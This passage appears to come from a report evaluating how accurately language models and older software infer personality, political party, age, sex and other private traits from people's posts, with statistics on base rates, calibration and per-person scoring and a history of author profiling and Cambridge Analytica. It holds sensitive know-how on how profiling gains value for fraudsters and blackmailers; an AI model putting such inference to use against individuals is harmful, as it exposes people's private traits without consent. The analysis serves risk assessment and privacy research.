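with the arcsine in radians. The formula follows from another measure, Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For bell-shaped data it equals (2/π) arcsin(r), as *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) sets out. The two shares add up to one, so the share in the right order is half of one plus Kendall's figure.

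| Correlation | Chance of ordering two people correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

In *Common language effect size for correlations*, Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) credit this way of explaining a correlation to Dunlap, who proposed it in 1994, and show that the same percentage has a second meaning. For example, fathers' and sons' heights correlate at about 0.4, which gives 63 per cent. This is also the chance that a man is taller than average if his father is. For a profiler with a correlation of 0.3, about 60 per cent of the people it places above average on a trait really are above average, compared with 50 per cent if it guessed at random.

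### Noise in the questionnaire

Part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is the questionnaire's fault. People who fill in the same personality test twice, a few weeks apart, don't get exactly the same score. The test's reliability expresses how consistent it is, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect consistency. Noise in either set of scores weakens the correlation between them, an effect known as attenuation. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

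observed r = true r × √(reliability of test × reliability of prediction)

If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, even a model that estimated everyone's true traits perfectly could reach a correlation of only √0.7, or about 0.84, with the questionnaire scores. The gap between 0.84 and 1 would come from measurement error in the questionnaire rather than from errors by the model.

Evaluators can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation. They have good reason to correct for noise in the questionnaire, because a scam depends on the person's actual character, not their answers on a form. An observed correlation of 0.3 then becomes 0.3 / 0.84, or about 0.36. But they shouldn't correct for noise in the predictions, because a misuser has to use the predictions as they are. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If the night-shift worker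 from the invented post filled in the questionnaire during the same bad autumn, her low mood would affect both her posts and her answers, and the correlation would overstate how well the model predicts her lasting temperament.

A model can repeat the same mistakes every time it scores a person, so a reliable prediction can still be wrong. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) had models score the personalities of 518 American adults from interview transcripts. One model's trait scores agreed closely across three runs on the same interviews, with reliabilities of 0.81 or more. But no model's scores correlated with the questionnaire at more than 0.27, even on the best single question. Repeated runs on the same text are also an easy test of consistency. A harder test is to give the model two separate halves of a person's posts and check whether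 the two profiles match.

### Rare characteristics

Any given weakness that a criminal could exploit affects only a minority of people, so even a fairly accurate detector can flag more people wrongly than correctly. Suppose that 2 per cent of a million people have a gambling problem. A detector has a recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, of 80 per cent, so it finds 16,000 of the 20,000 affected people. Its specificity, the share of unaffected people it correctly leaves alone, is 90 per cent, so it also wrongly flags 98,000 people.

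| | Has the problem | Doesn't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16,000 | 98,000 | 114,000 |
| Not flagged | 4,000 | 882,000 | 886,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags 16,000 people rightly and 98,000 wrongly, so its precision is 14 per cent. Six out of seven people on the list don't gamble too much. Its accuracy is 89.8 per cent, which is worse than the 98 per cent that anyone could get by saying no to everyone. In general,

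precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

where the base rate is how common the characteristic is in the population.

A fraudster may find this list useful, because messaging the 98,000 people wrongly included costs almost nothing. Fourteen per cent of the people on the list are problem gamblers, which is seven times the base rate. If one problem gambler in a hundred falls for the scam and nobody else does, sending 114,000 messages to the people on the list produces 160 victims, compared with 23 if the same number are sent at random.

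False positives seriously harm the people flagged if the list goes to an employer or an insurer, who would turn away six people without a gambling problem for every one who has it. So a detector that is accurate enough for a criminal can be far too inaccurate for an institution that acts on its output.

Weak correlations likewise become more useful when someone can choose from the top of a list. If scores are bell-shaped and the correlation is only 0.3, nearly one in ten of the people the model ranks in its top 1 per cent would actually be in the top 2 per cent for that trait. That is about five times the 2 per cent expected by chance. The same model would order a random pair of people correctly only 60 per cent of the time.

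Tests can hide the base rate. If evaluators try the gambling detector on 500 people with the problem and 500 without, it flags 400 correctly and 50 wrongly, so its precision appears to be 89 per cent. A sample that matches the population, however, contains too few people with the problem to measure recall precisely. Among 500 ordinary volunteers, only about ten would have it, and finding eight of them would be compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 50 to 94 per cent. It is better to recruit extra people who have the characteristic, measure recall on them and specificity on a comparison group, and then use the formula to calculate precision at the real base rate.

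### What to compare the model with

All these figures need a baseline, and the simplest is always guessing the most common answer. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, asked three models to infer the characteristics of 1,000 Twitter users from single posts. The users had given their true details in a survey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got their race right 79 per cent of the time, but always guessing White would have scored the same, because 79 per cent of the users were White. The model correctly identified the race of 96 per cent of the White users but only 17 per cent of the Black users. It beat the baseline for gender, with 69 per cent against 54, and slightly for political ideology, with 35 against 31. On the other six attributes it did no better than the baseline. The other two models refused to answer for at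 least 76 per cent of posts, so their accuracy on the rest means little.

Lenient marking can also make a model look better than it is. In most cases in the interview study by Zhu and colleagues, more than 70 per cent of guesses on a five-point scale came within one point of the true answer, but agreement with the true answers was close to what chance would produce. Multiple-choice questions have a similar effect. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three students' handwritten answers to a question about happiness and asked them to match the answers to a male of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. Claude Fable 5 matched the 17-year-old correctly in 33 of 36 trials. When it had to estimate his age without the options, it came within three years, or gave a range that included 17, only 26 per cent of the time.

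A stronger baseline is to guess from age and sex alone. Depression, loneliness and voting all vary with both, and writing often reveals both. A model could therefore infer that a writer is a young woman, give the stereotypical answer for young women, and do fairly well without noticing anything else about her. To find out how much more a model can do, researchers measure incremental validity, which is how much a new source of information improves predictions over what was already known. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* uses the usual design, predicting diagnoses in people's medical records from their Facebook posts alone, from their age, sex and race alone, and from everything together. The posts' incremental validity is the improvement of the third prediction over the second.

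Reading people's posts can add little to what their age and gender already predict. *Head versus heart*, a study of Facebook users, found that age and gender alone predicted depression scores with a correlation of 0.253. Language alone reached 0.312, and all three together reached 0.321. These correlations imply that adding language to age and gender raised the chance of correctly ranking two people by depression score from about 58 per cent to about 60. For loneliness, the chance rose from about 54 per cent to between 56 and 57. Reporting only the 0.312 would have overstated how much the posts added. The study used older language models than today's chatbots, and newer ones may well extract more.

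Evaluators can test a chatbot with and without the posts in the same way. They can also check whether it correctly orders two people of the same age and sex, or include people who defy the stereotype. Lee deliberately included such a person, the 17-year-old, who wrote the most formal and hedged of the three answers. The three weakest models usually attributed that answer to one of the adults. Three texts are far too few to show how often models make this mistake, but a large test could include a group of such people and report their results separately.

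Whether a guess based on a stereotype should raise the model's score depends on what the misuser already knows. Employers can usually estimate applicants' age and sex from a CV, so they learn nothing new from a model that guesses from these. A fraudster looking at a pseudonymous account knows neither. If the model infers that the writer is a 75-year-old widow and concludes from this alone that she may be lonely, the fraudster has learned something useful. A scorer should not dismiss that result just because the reasoning was crude.

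A classical classifier is software trained to predict one characteristic from features such as word counts. It should be one of the baselines because misusers could have been using one for years. Di Cursi and colleagues describe an earlier test on myPersonality users in which a simple regression beat GPT-3 with most of the prompts tried, and none of their own five models surpassed the best older systems. The language models in both tests are old now. But even a language model that only matched a classifier would make misuse somewhat easier, because training a classifier takes posts from many people whose characteristics are known, which a research group may have but a jealous former partner doesn't.

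Human readers are the last baseline, and they need to see the same texts as the model. Di Cursi and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 155 Czech participants each wrote four short letters. Both the participants' partners and outside raters judged the participants' personalities better than GPT-4 did. The partners had known the participants for years, so the outside raters are the fairer comparison. Evaluators should also record how long the readers took and what they were paid, since a model that is only as accurate as the readers may still be far cheaper.

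### Confidence and abstention

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80 per cent of the people it calls nurses with 80 per cent confidence should be nurses. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) separates this from ranking, which is whether the model is more confident about its right answers than its wrong ones. A model can rank well and be badly calibrated, for example by saying 99 per cent when it is right and 90 per cent when it is guessing. Ranking matters more for misuse such as fraud, because a fraudster could discard every answer below 95 per cent. If an employer believes the model's stated confidence in a particular answer, calibration matters more.

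Lee's six models differed widely in calibration. DeepSeek V4 was right 23 per cent of the time and 88 per cent confident on average, while Claude Fable 5 was right 94 per cent of the time and only 67 per cent confident. For five of the six, answers given with higher confidence were no more likely to be correct. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a larger test of a different task, naming the author of a text, found a similar split between developers. Claude models were underconfident, whereas DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 43 per cent confident on average and right 5 per cent of the time. Calibration at naming authors may not carry over to inferring their traits, since recognising a known writer is a different ability.

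The evidence for personality is older and discouraging. When Piastra and Catellani gave GPT-4o fewer and fewer of a person's tweets, the correlations between its estimates and the true scores fell towards zero, but its confidence stayed fairly high. *Social-HUMINT* (2026) found apparent underconfidence instead, as the model's confidence was lower than the ratings that 14 participants gave its inferences about them. But the Barnum effect may have raised those ratings, so the model's low confidence could have been justified.

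Confidence scores are useful mainly because a profiler can ignore every guess below a chosen minimum, which leaves fewer but usually better guesses. In *Conf-Profile* (2025), a system for profiling users, raising the minimum in steps increased precision but cut average recall from 81 per cent to 46. A test should therefore report precision at several levels of coverage, the share of people for whom the model gives an answer. A model that profiles only one person in twenty, but almost always correctly, would have low overall recall and still be useful to a blackmailer.

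Leaving out the people a system fails on can be just as misleading. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested several profilers on the age and sex of 208 Reddit users. Du and colleagues' AutoProfiler was right 82 per cent of the time for users whom every method could handle. It couldn't finish for 64 of the 208, mostly people with very long histories, and counting those failures lowered its score to 57 per cent. Both numbers are informative, but the second is closer to the accuracy someone would get by running it on everybody.

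Evaluators also need texts that don't contain enough information for an answer, so that the model should abstain. *DAIQ* (2025) gives models questions that contain no demographic information, asks about the people who wrote them, and checks whether the models abstain. The hospital post could test the same thing for politics. A model that confidently names the writer's party is guessing from almost no evidence, even if the guess is right.

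### The person as the unit

A profile describes a person, so tests should score results per person. Many score them per post because posts are plentiful, and this can distort a score in either direction. Most posts reveal nothing about any given characteristic. In the Reddit data used by Khan and colleagues, the posts that their system cited as evidence for someone's age or sex made up about 3 per cent of that person's history. A model that learns nothing from 97 posts but finds the answer in the other three has profiled the writer successfully, even though its average score per post would be very low. This is one reason why the weak results of Pagan and colleagues, who used single posts averaging 92 characters, are little evidence of what a model could infer from a whole account.

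Counting posts instead of people also exaggerates how much evidence a test contains. Ten thousand posts by a thousand people are still only a thousand cases, and one person with 5,000 posts can dominate the average. It is better to give the model everything a volunteer has written, collect one answer for each characteristic, and weight every volunteer equally. The model can then combine faint clues from different posts, as someone misusing it would want.

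Phrases are an even worse unit for scoring. Organisations that anonymise documents often check their work by counting how many names, places and dates they have masked. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, SPIA, that instead measures what a reader could still infer about each person. Its 675 documents are 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 531 synthetic online texts. Annotators identified 1,712 people in them and 7,040 facts about those people, in 15 categories such as age, occupation and passport number. After an anonymiser has processed a document, a model tries to work out who is in it and what is true of each person. A partly right answer, such as California for Los Angeles, earns half a mark.

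Oh and colleagues calculate protection in two ways. The collective rate is the share of all facts in the document that the model cannot infer after anonymisation. The individual rate is the same share calculated for each person, then averaged. Suppose the model can still infer two of the eight facts about the writer and both facts about her mother from an anonymised version of the hospital post. The collective rate is 60 per cent, because six of the ten facts are protected. The individual rate is 37.5 per cent, the average of 75 per cent for the writer and zero for her mother. The individual rate is lower because it gives the mother, whose facts are all exposed, the same weight as her daughter.

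One conventional anonymiser masked 94 per cent of the identifying words in the court judgments and almost every direct identifier, such as a name. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the attacker, could still infer about two-thirds of the information from what was left, giving a collective protection rate of 33 per cent. Another method, which repeatedly rewrites a text to protect one chosen person, often protected the others in the judgments less well. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing the rewriting, it protected 47 per cent of the facts about the applicant but only 36 per cent of the facts about everyone in the case.

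The 33 per cent figure comes from long, detailed court judgments, and the same anonymiser reached 60 per cent on the short online texts. The judgments are public, so the attacking model may have recognised some cases. SPIA also gives every fact equal weight, so revealing someone's sex counts as much as revealing their passport number. A profiling test could keep the individual rate but weight each fact by the harm it would do, although the right weights would depend on who was misusing the profile.

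## What did earlier research learn about reading people from text?

Linguists worked out facts about strangers from their writing long before computers could. In a kidnapping case of the 1970s, the American linguist Roger Shuy examined a ransom note that told the family to leave the money on the "devil strip". People around Akron, Ohio, use that name for the grass between the pavement and the road. The writer had also misspelled easy words but spelled harder ones correctly, which suggested an educated person pretending to be uneducated. Shuy told the police to look for an educated man from Akron, and one of their suspects fit that description.

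This sort of reading depends on an expert happening to notice the right clue, and critics object that nobody can test it. Author profiling uses counting instead of an expert's judgment. Researchers collect writing by people whose age, sex or personality they know, turn each person's writing into numbers, and train a program to predict the characteristic from those numbers. Then they test the program on people whose writing wasn't used in training.

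### Style and content

Some of the numbers describe style, such as how often a person uses "the", "of" or "we". These words depend less on the topic than other words do, and most writers choose them without thinking. Other numbers describe content, or what the person writes about. In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) summarise early findings that women use "I" and "me" more than men do, men use more articles, and older writers use more plural pronouns and more verbs in the future tense. Style can also reveal a writer's native language, because habits carry over from it. For instance, Russian has no articles, so a Russian speaker writing in English may leave out "the".

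For personality, most researchers used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words from lists drawn up by human judges, such as words for family, the body or negative emotions. Researchers using it found, for example, that neurotic people use more negative emotion words, as one would expect. But the lists miss whatever their makers didn't think of. A study of 406 bloggers found that agreeable people write "hug" more often, and LIWC had no category for physical affection.

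Personality studies were also much smaller than studies of age and sex, because personality scores require each person to fill in a questionnaire. One much-cited study of everyday speech had 96 participants. Bloggers often put their age and sex on their profiles, so one team could study 19,320 of them. Another study covered 184,000 Twitter users by guessing their sex automatically from keywords in their profiles.

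Small samples reveal few of the links between word use and personal traits. Schwartz and colleagues, who had about 75,000 participants, tested how many words and phrases they could link to a person's sex using smaller samples. They found none with 50 people, seven with 500, and 13,152 with 50,000. Small samples may explain some of the contradictions in the older literature. For example, several large studies found that women use more emoticons, while a study of 100 teenage bloggers found that men do.

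### The PAN competitions

Results from different teams were hard to compare until they worked on the same texts. PAN, a long-running series of competitions in analysing digital text, added author profiling in 2013. The organisers release writing by people whose characteristics they know, and teams train their software on it. The organisers then test the software on writing by other people, which the teams never see. The first profiling competition covered age and sex, and later ones added personality, regional varieties of a language, and whether an account belonged to a person or a bot.

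Software identifying a person's sex usually had to choose between two equally common answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. In 2018, the best software using only the text of English tweets was right 82.2 per cent of the time. GPT-4 later beat that score on tweets from the same competition. Bots were easier to spot, and in 2019 the best entries identified them about 96 per cent of the time in English and 93 per cent in Spanish.

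In 2016 the organisers made the task more realistic by having teams train their software on tweets and then testing it on other kinds of writing, such as blogs. Classifiers generally lose accuracy when the two kinds of writing aren't fairly similar, because what they learn is partly specific to the platform. In an example relayed by Schwartz and colleagues, "crude" may be a negative word in a student's essay, but it usually describes oil in a report on the energy industry. A program that has learned to count the word as a sign of bad temper will wrongly label many petroleum analysts as bad-tempered.

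A classifier trained on tweets couldn't reliably profile the members of an advice forum, and training a new one required a few thousand forum members whose characteristics were already known. This was a serious obstacle for anyone who wanted to misuse profiling.

### What Facebook added

The myPersonality app, whose users could donate their Facebook data along with their questionnaire answers, ended the shortage of personality scores. The first widely noticed result used Likes, the pages and posts people had clicked to show approval, rather than text. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) reduced 55,814 different Likes from 58,466 American volunteers to 100 underlying patterns of taste. They used these patterns to predict characteristics ranging from age to drug use, always testing on people left out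 of the training.

The most quoted figures were that the model could tell Democrats from Republicans in 85 per cent of cases and gay men from straight men in 88 per cent. The 85 per cent is the chance that, given one Democrat and one Republican, the model would correctly identify which was which, not the share of people it would sort into the right party. If its scores follow the usual bell curve and the parties are the same size, that share would be about 77 per cent.

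The difference is greater for sexual orientation, because only 4.3 per cent of the men in the sample were labelled gay. Under the same assumption, a cut-off that wrongly flagged one straight man in ten would find about 65 per cent of the gay men, and fewer than a quarter of the men it flagged would be gay. In a country that persecutes gay men, such a list could endanger everyone on it. The predictions didn't depend on open disclosure, since fewer than 5 per cent of the men and women labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page.

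For personality, the correlations with questionnaire scores ranged from about 0.3 to 0.43, with openness the highest. Kosinski and colleagues concluded that Likes were roughly as informative as the openness test, because people who took that test twice got scores that correlated at only 0.50. The conclusion is fair, but the achievement is modest because the test had just 20 questions for five traits, so only four were about openness. A perfect predictor of the underlying trait could have reached a correlation of √0.50, or about 0.71, with the test scores.

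Schwartz and colleagues then studied what people wrote. Their volunteers had posted 15.4 million status updates, averaging about 4,100 words per person. They used the data, rather than LIWC's lists, to find which words, short phrases and topics mattered. They trained their models on three-quarters of the people and tested them on the rest.

| Characteristic | LIWC's word lists | Words, phrases and topics |
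|---|---|---|
| Sex (share correct) | 78.4% | 91.9% |
| Age (correlation) | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Openness | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Extraversion | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The result for sex is strong, since always answering "female" would have been right for only 62 per cent of these volunteers. The result for age is also strong, though it was helped by the sample's wide age range, from 13-year-olds complaining about homework to people in their sixties. Predictions of personality were better than those from the word lists, but personality remained far harder to predict than sex or age. Many of the clues make sense in hindsight. For example, introverts wrote more about computers, reading and Japanese cartoons, and neurotic people wrote "sick of" as well as "depressed".

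Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, refined the method and evaluated it as psychologists would a new questionnaire. They trained their program on 66,732 people from the same app and tested it on 4,824 others. The average correlation between its predictions and self-reported traits was 0.38. It was 0.34 for people who answered 20 questions and 0.41 for those who answered 100, so some of the program's apparent error came from short questionnaires.

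They also found a weakness that a single correlation doesn't show. The program's scores for different traits were more correlated with each other than the questionnaire's were, at 0.29 on average compared with 0.19. People it rated as conscientious, for example, were too likely to be rated as agreeable as well. A profile made of five such scores therefore contains less information than it seems to.

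### Does a computer know you better than your spouse?

In 2015 Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared a computer's predictions from Facebook Likes with the judgments of people who knew the person. The study used data from 86,220 volunteers who had answered 100 questions about themselves, some of whom had also asked friends or relatives to rate them. According to the University of Cambridge's press release, *Facebook's Infection*, the computer was more accurate than a colleague with ten Likes, a friend or housemate with 70, a parent or sibling with 150, and a spouse with 300. The average user had about 227 Likes.

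"Beat" here means agreeing more closely with what people said about themselves. The program had been trained on such self-descriptions, whereas a wife who correctly rated her husband as touchier than he admits would be scored as less accurate. The friends and relatives also answered only ten questions, two for each trait, which makes their ratings noisy. The comparison figures for relatives and spouses came from Connelly and Ones (2010), which pooled earlier studies of how well people judge one another, so the computer and the spouses were not judging the same people.

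Park and colleagues used the same sort of two-question rating and were more cautious. For 745 people rated by a friend, the friend's rating correlated with the self-report at 0.32 and the program's at 0.39, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They pointed out that friends' ratings in other studies usually correlate with self-reports at 0.40 to 0.60. Noise in the two-question ratings could explain much of the gap between 0.32 and that range. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.5, for example, correcting for it would raise the friends' correlation from 0.32 to 0.45.

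Later evidence goes against the press release. *Digital data and personality* (2024) pooled 30 samples in which people judged others' personalities and 42 studies in which computers did. The human judgments correlated with self-reports at between 0.38 and 0.57, depending on the trait, and the computer predictions at 0.30. The two groups of studies covered different people and different material, so this comparison isn't equal either. Still, software of that generation probably didn't judge people's personalities better than their families did.

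### Why the correlations stay between 0.3 and 0.4

Reviews have found similar correlations between people's digital footprints and their personality traits. Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018), in *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media*, found average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Marengo and Montag (2020), in *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining*, found an average correlation of 0.34 across 23 Facebook studies. They concluded that such predictions might be useful for describing groups but couldn't be used to assess individuals.

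Seventeen of the 23 studies used myPersonality data, so their agreement is closer to the result of one large study analysed 17 ways than to 17 separate confirmations.

One of the studies that Marengo and Montag list is an exception, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.71. It used the fragment of myPersonality with 250 people and tested its model on the same people it was trained on. Given thousands of words to choose from, a program can always find some that happen to fit 250 people, but most of them will be useless for profiling anyone else. The large studies that tested on new people found correlations about half as high.

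Noise in the questionnaires is one reason for the ceiling, as the difference between the short and long tests showed, but it can't be the whole reason. If the 100-question test had a reliability of 0.8, correcting for the noise would raise a correlation of 0.41 only to 0.46. Income is a useful comparison because people know their income much better than they know their own conscientiousness. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates, and the correlation still reached only 0.43.

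A larger part of the explanation is probably that a trait is a tendency across a whole life, while a Facebook page records a small part of that life, arranged for an audience. The psychologist Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that correlations between personality tests and what people do seldom rise much above 0.3. Psychologists have since quoted 0.3 to 0.4 as an upper limit, and both Azucar and colleagues and Schwartz and colleagues compare their results with it. But it is a rule of thumb about behaviour in particular situations, and the judgments of friends who have seen someone in many situations regularly exceed it. Kosinski and colleagues also found diminishing returns from more of the same material, with each additional Like improving their predictions by less than the one before.

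The last reason is that these programs counted words without understanding them. "I lied to my husband about money" and "My husband lied to me about money" contain almost the same words. While counting was the only method, researchers could not tell how much of the ceiling came from this and how much came from what people leave out of their posts.

### Cambridge Analytica

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica made this research famous, mostly by exaggerating it. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, built a separate quiz app for the consultancy's parent company, SCL. A few hundred thousand people took the quiz. At the time, Facebook allowed apps to collect data about their users' friends, which myPersonality had chosen not to do. Facebook later estimated that Kogan's app might have obtained data on as many as 87 million people.

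Alexander Nix, the company's chief executive, told audiences in 2016 that the company could predict the personality of every adult in the United States and match political messages to it. His statement combines two claims, that the company knew people's personalities and that using this knowledge changed how they voted.

The published research supports a weak version of the first claim. It found correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 for volunteers who had shared plenty of Likes or posts, but it didn't show that anyone could do as well for a whole electorate, many of whom had little or no Facebook history. Kogan's app couldn't show this either, because the users' friends had never taken the quiz, so there was nothing to check their predicted scores against.

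Kogan later said that the predictions were six times as likely to get all five of a person's traits wrong as to get all five right. One would expect roughly that ratio from a system that worked about as well as the published ones, so his remark doesn't show that the predictions were worthless. The ratio depends on what counts as right. If a program sorts people into low, middle and high thirds on each trait, a correlation of 0.3 would let it pick the correct third about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by guessing. If the traits are unrelated, it would then be five times as likely to get all five wrong as all five right.

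There is no good public evidence for the second claim. Britain's Information Commissioner investigated the company and reported in 2020 that its methods were mostly standard and that people inside it had doubted their accuracy. Nobody has shown that its personality scores changed the result of an election, or even that they improved on the party registers and consumer data that campaigns already buy.

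Some people still wrongly cite the scandal as proof that software can read and steer a population, and others wrongly cite the debunking as proof that profiling doesn't work. Even a weak correlation helps someone who only wants to pick out the highest-scoring people from a long list. The company also took millions of people's data without asking them, which would have been wrong even if every prediction had failed.

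### What language models changed

All these systems needed a training set of labelled people. Park and colleagues used more than 66,000 people, excluded anyone who had written fewer than 1,000 words, and fitted a separate model for each of the five traits. To predict a sixth characteristic, they would have needed another questionnaire and another round of training. No such training set existed for the questions a criminal might ask, such as whether someone is hiding a debt from her husband, and collecting one would have been very hard.

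Someone using a chatbot doesn't have to collect thousands of labelled examples, and can ask about a person's debts as easily as about their extraversion. Profiling is therefore no longer limited to the universities, platforms and companies that could collect those examples.

Language models can also use rare expressions, which the older programs discarded. To keep the statistics manageable, Schwartz and colleagues and Park and colleagues ignored every word or phrase used by fewer than 1 per cent of their participants, or 700 people in a sample of 70,000. That cutoff would have removed Shuy's "devil strip" and the "hook turn" that placed a Reddit user in Melbourne. The rarest expressions are often the most revealing, but a program trained only on its own sample can't learn what they mean. A language model has already been trained on other text about them, so it can combine the breadth of the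 counting programs with something like a linguist's ability to interpret a single clue. The advantage is probably smaller for personality, where a single phrase is seldom conclusive.

Anyone who built a classifier needed a set of people whose traits were already labelled. By keeping some of those people out of the training set and testing the classifier on them, they could measure how often it was wrong. Someone who pastes a stranger's posts into a chatbot needs no labelled data, but gets a fluent answer without any measure of how often such answers are wrong.

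## How well do models infer political attitudes?

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of how often chatbots guess a person's political party wrong. It tested whether two language models could tell Republicans from Democrats, including from writing that wasn't about politics.

Some of the writers came from Debate.org, a site where pairs of users argued for and against a proposition. Members could state their party, and 3,511 debaters identified as Republican or Democrat, in almost equal numbers. Between 2007 and 2018 they wrote 22,265 arguments on topics from religion to fashion.

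Reddit doesn't ask its members which party they support, so the researchers inferred it from votes on their comments in two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats. From each forum, they sampled 1,000 people whose comments there had earned more upvotes than downvotes on average. They collected up to 100 recent comments by each person, left out those from the two partisan forums, and combined the person's comments in each remaining forum into one text. This gave them 45,960 texts by 1,992 people. GPT-4o sorted the forums into Debate.org's 23 topics, and the researchers treated every topic except politics as general.

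To check the Reddit labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the partisan forums and guessed each writer's party. Their guesses matched the label 85 per cent of the time on average, and their majority vote matched it 92 per cent of the time, so the labels seem mostly sound. These figures don't show how well people would do at the models' task, because the researchers read comments from political forums, while the models mostly read text about other things.

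Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, both from 2024. For each text, the models had to answer "Republican" or "Democratic" and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The results are reported as macro-F1. For two groups of similar size, this is close to the share of correct answers, and random guessing scores about 0.5. On single texts, GPT-4o scored 0.647 for Debate.org and 0.624 for Reddit, while Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534.

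### From single texts to a person

Most people write more than one text, so the researchers combined the guesses about each person in three ways. Suppose GPT-4o reads seven texts by the same writer. It guesses Republican for four, each with a confidence of 2, and Democrat for three, with confidences of 2, 2 and 5. A majority vote labels the writer a Republican. A confidence-weighted vote adds up the confidences for each party and labels the writer a Democrat, by 9 to 8. The maximum-confidence method counts only the texts with the highest confidence, here the one with a confidence of 5, and also labels the writer a Democrat.

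Combining the predictions from each user's texts helped most on Reddit. For texts on general topics, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.606 per text to 0.772 per user with the confidence-weighted vote, and to 0.799 with the maximum-confidence method.

Combining weak guesses from several texts can produce a more accurate one. Suppose a model is right about 60 per cent of texts and its errors are independent. With 25 texts, the majority is wrong only if 12 or fewer guesses are right, which happens about 15 per cent of the time. With 101 texts, the majority is wrong about 2 per cent of the time.

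Combining posts by one author improves accuracy less than this because whatever misleads the model in one post tends to mislead it in others. A Democrat in rural Texas who hunts, drives a pickup and goes to church may look like a Republican in all three forums. Suppose three-quarters of people are typical of their party, and the model is right about 70 per cent of their texts. The other quarter are untypical, and it is right about only 30 per cent of theirs. The model is still right about 60 per cent of texts overall, but a majority vote over 25 texts now gets only 74 per cent of people right. The vote is nearly always wrong for the untypical quarter, and adding posts makes it more likely to be wrong, so accuracy would not exceed 75 per cent however many posts were used.

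The five annotators may have tended to make the same mistakes. Each was right 85 per cent of the time, so if their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 97 per cent of the time, but it was right only 92 per cent. The gap is only two or three of the 50 comments, though.

Shared errors are clearer in a stricter version of the Reddit test. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise political text, then used it to remove such text from the general topics for half of the users. On the remaining text, GPT-4o scored 0.578 for single texts, 0.613 with a majority vote and 0.722 with the maximum-confidence method. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding the few texts that revealed the writer's politics, rather than from averaging many weak clues. In the main Reddit test, the maximum-confidence method used an average of 2.4 of each person's 21 general texts.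 Someone who deleted their comments in those two or three forums might be much harder to classify, although nobody tested this.

GPT-4o's advantage over older software also depended on combining its guesses by confidence. On single general texts from Debate.org, there was no real difference between GPT-4o, which scored 0.619, and a simple word-counting classifier, which scored 0.612. GPT-4o pulled ahead when the researchers combined its guesses by confidence, but they combined the classifiers' guesses only by majority vote because, they said, such models give no confidence scores. Some do, including logistic regression, which produces a probability for every answer. Using those probabilities to combine the classifiers' guesses would probably narrow the gap.

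Few people using a chatbot would classify each post separately and take a majority vote, since they could paste in everything at once. Sucu, Zhou and colleagues tried something close to this in *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (2026), using posts from politics.com, an old American forum whose members had declared their affiliation. Seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, classified single posts as left or right. They were right 34 to 43 per cent of the time, which is below the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss because they could also answer "unknown". When they also had a summary of the author's other posts, they were right 54 to 74 per cent of the time.

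Extra text soon stopped helping much here too. Accuracy was 66 per cent with summaries of the ten most political posts and 70 per cent with summaries of the top fifty. Twenty random posts did as well as the fifty. The best result, 74 per cent, comes from only 200 test posts, so its margin of error is about six points either way. A 2008 method based on who quoted whom had reached 68 per cent on the same forum.

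### Which topics and words give people away

On Debate.org, GPT-4o inferred political attitudes almost as well from religious debates as from political ones, with an F1 per user of 0.742 compared with 0.750. Science (0.698) and health (0.687) came next. Sports, music, fashion and films were among the least revealing topics. Topics that were revealing on Debate.org also tended to be revealing on Reddit, with a correlation of 0.67 for GPT-4o. The models generally did better on topics whose language resembled that of political debates, and on topics that attracted the same people.

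Lee and colleagues also looked at which words were associated with GPT-4o's confidence in its guesses. In health debates, confidence was low for texts that mentioned "foods" and high for texts that mentioned "abortion". On Reddit, it was high for texts about cars that mentioned Tesla and texts about music that mentioned Taylor Swift. Democrats used some of the words associated with high confidence, such as "Rivian" (a brand of electric car), far more often than Republicans. But both parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally, so GPT-4o must have relied on what people said about those topics. The analysis doesn't prove that any particular word caused a guess, since a text that mentions Tesla may contain other clues.

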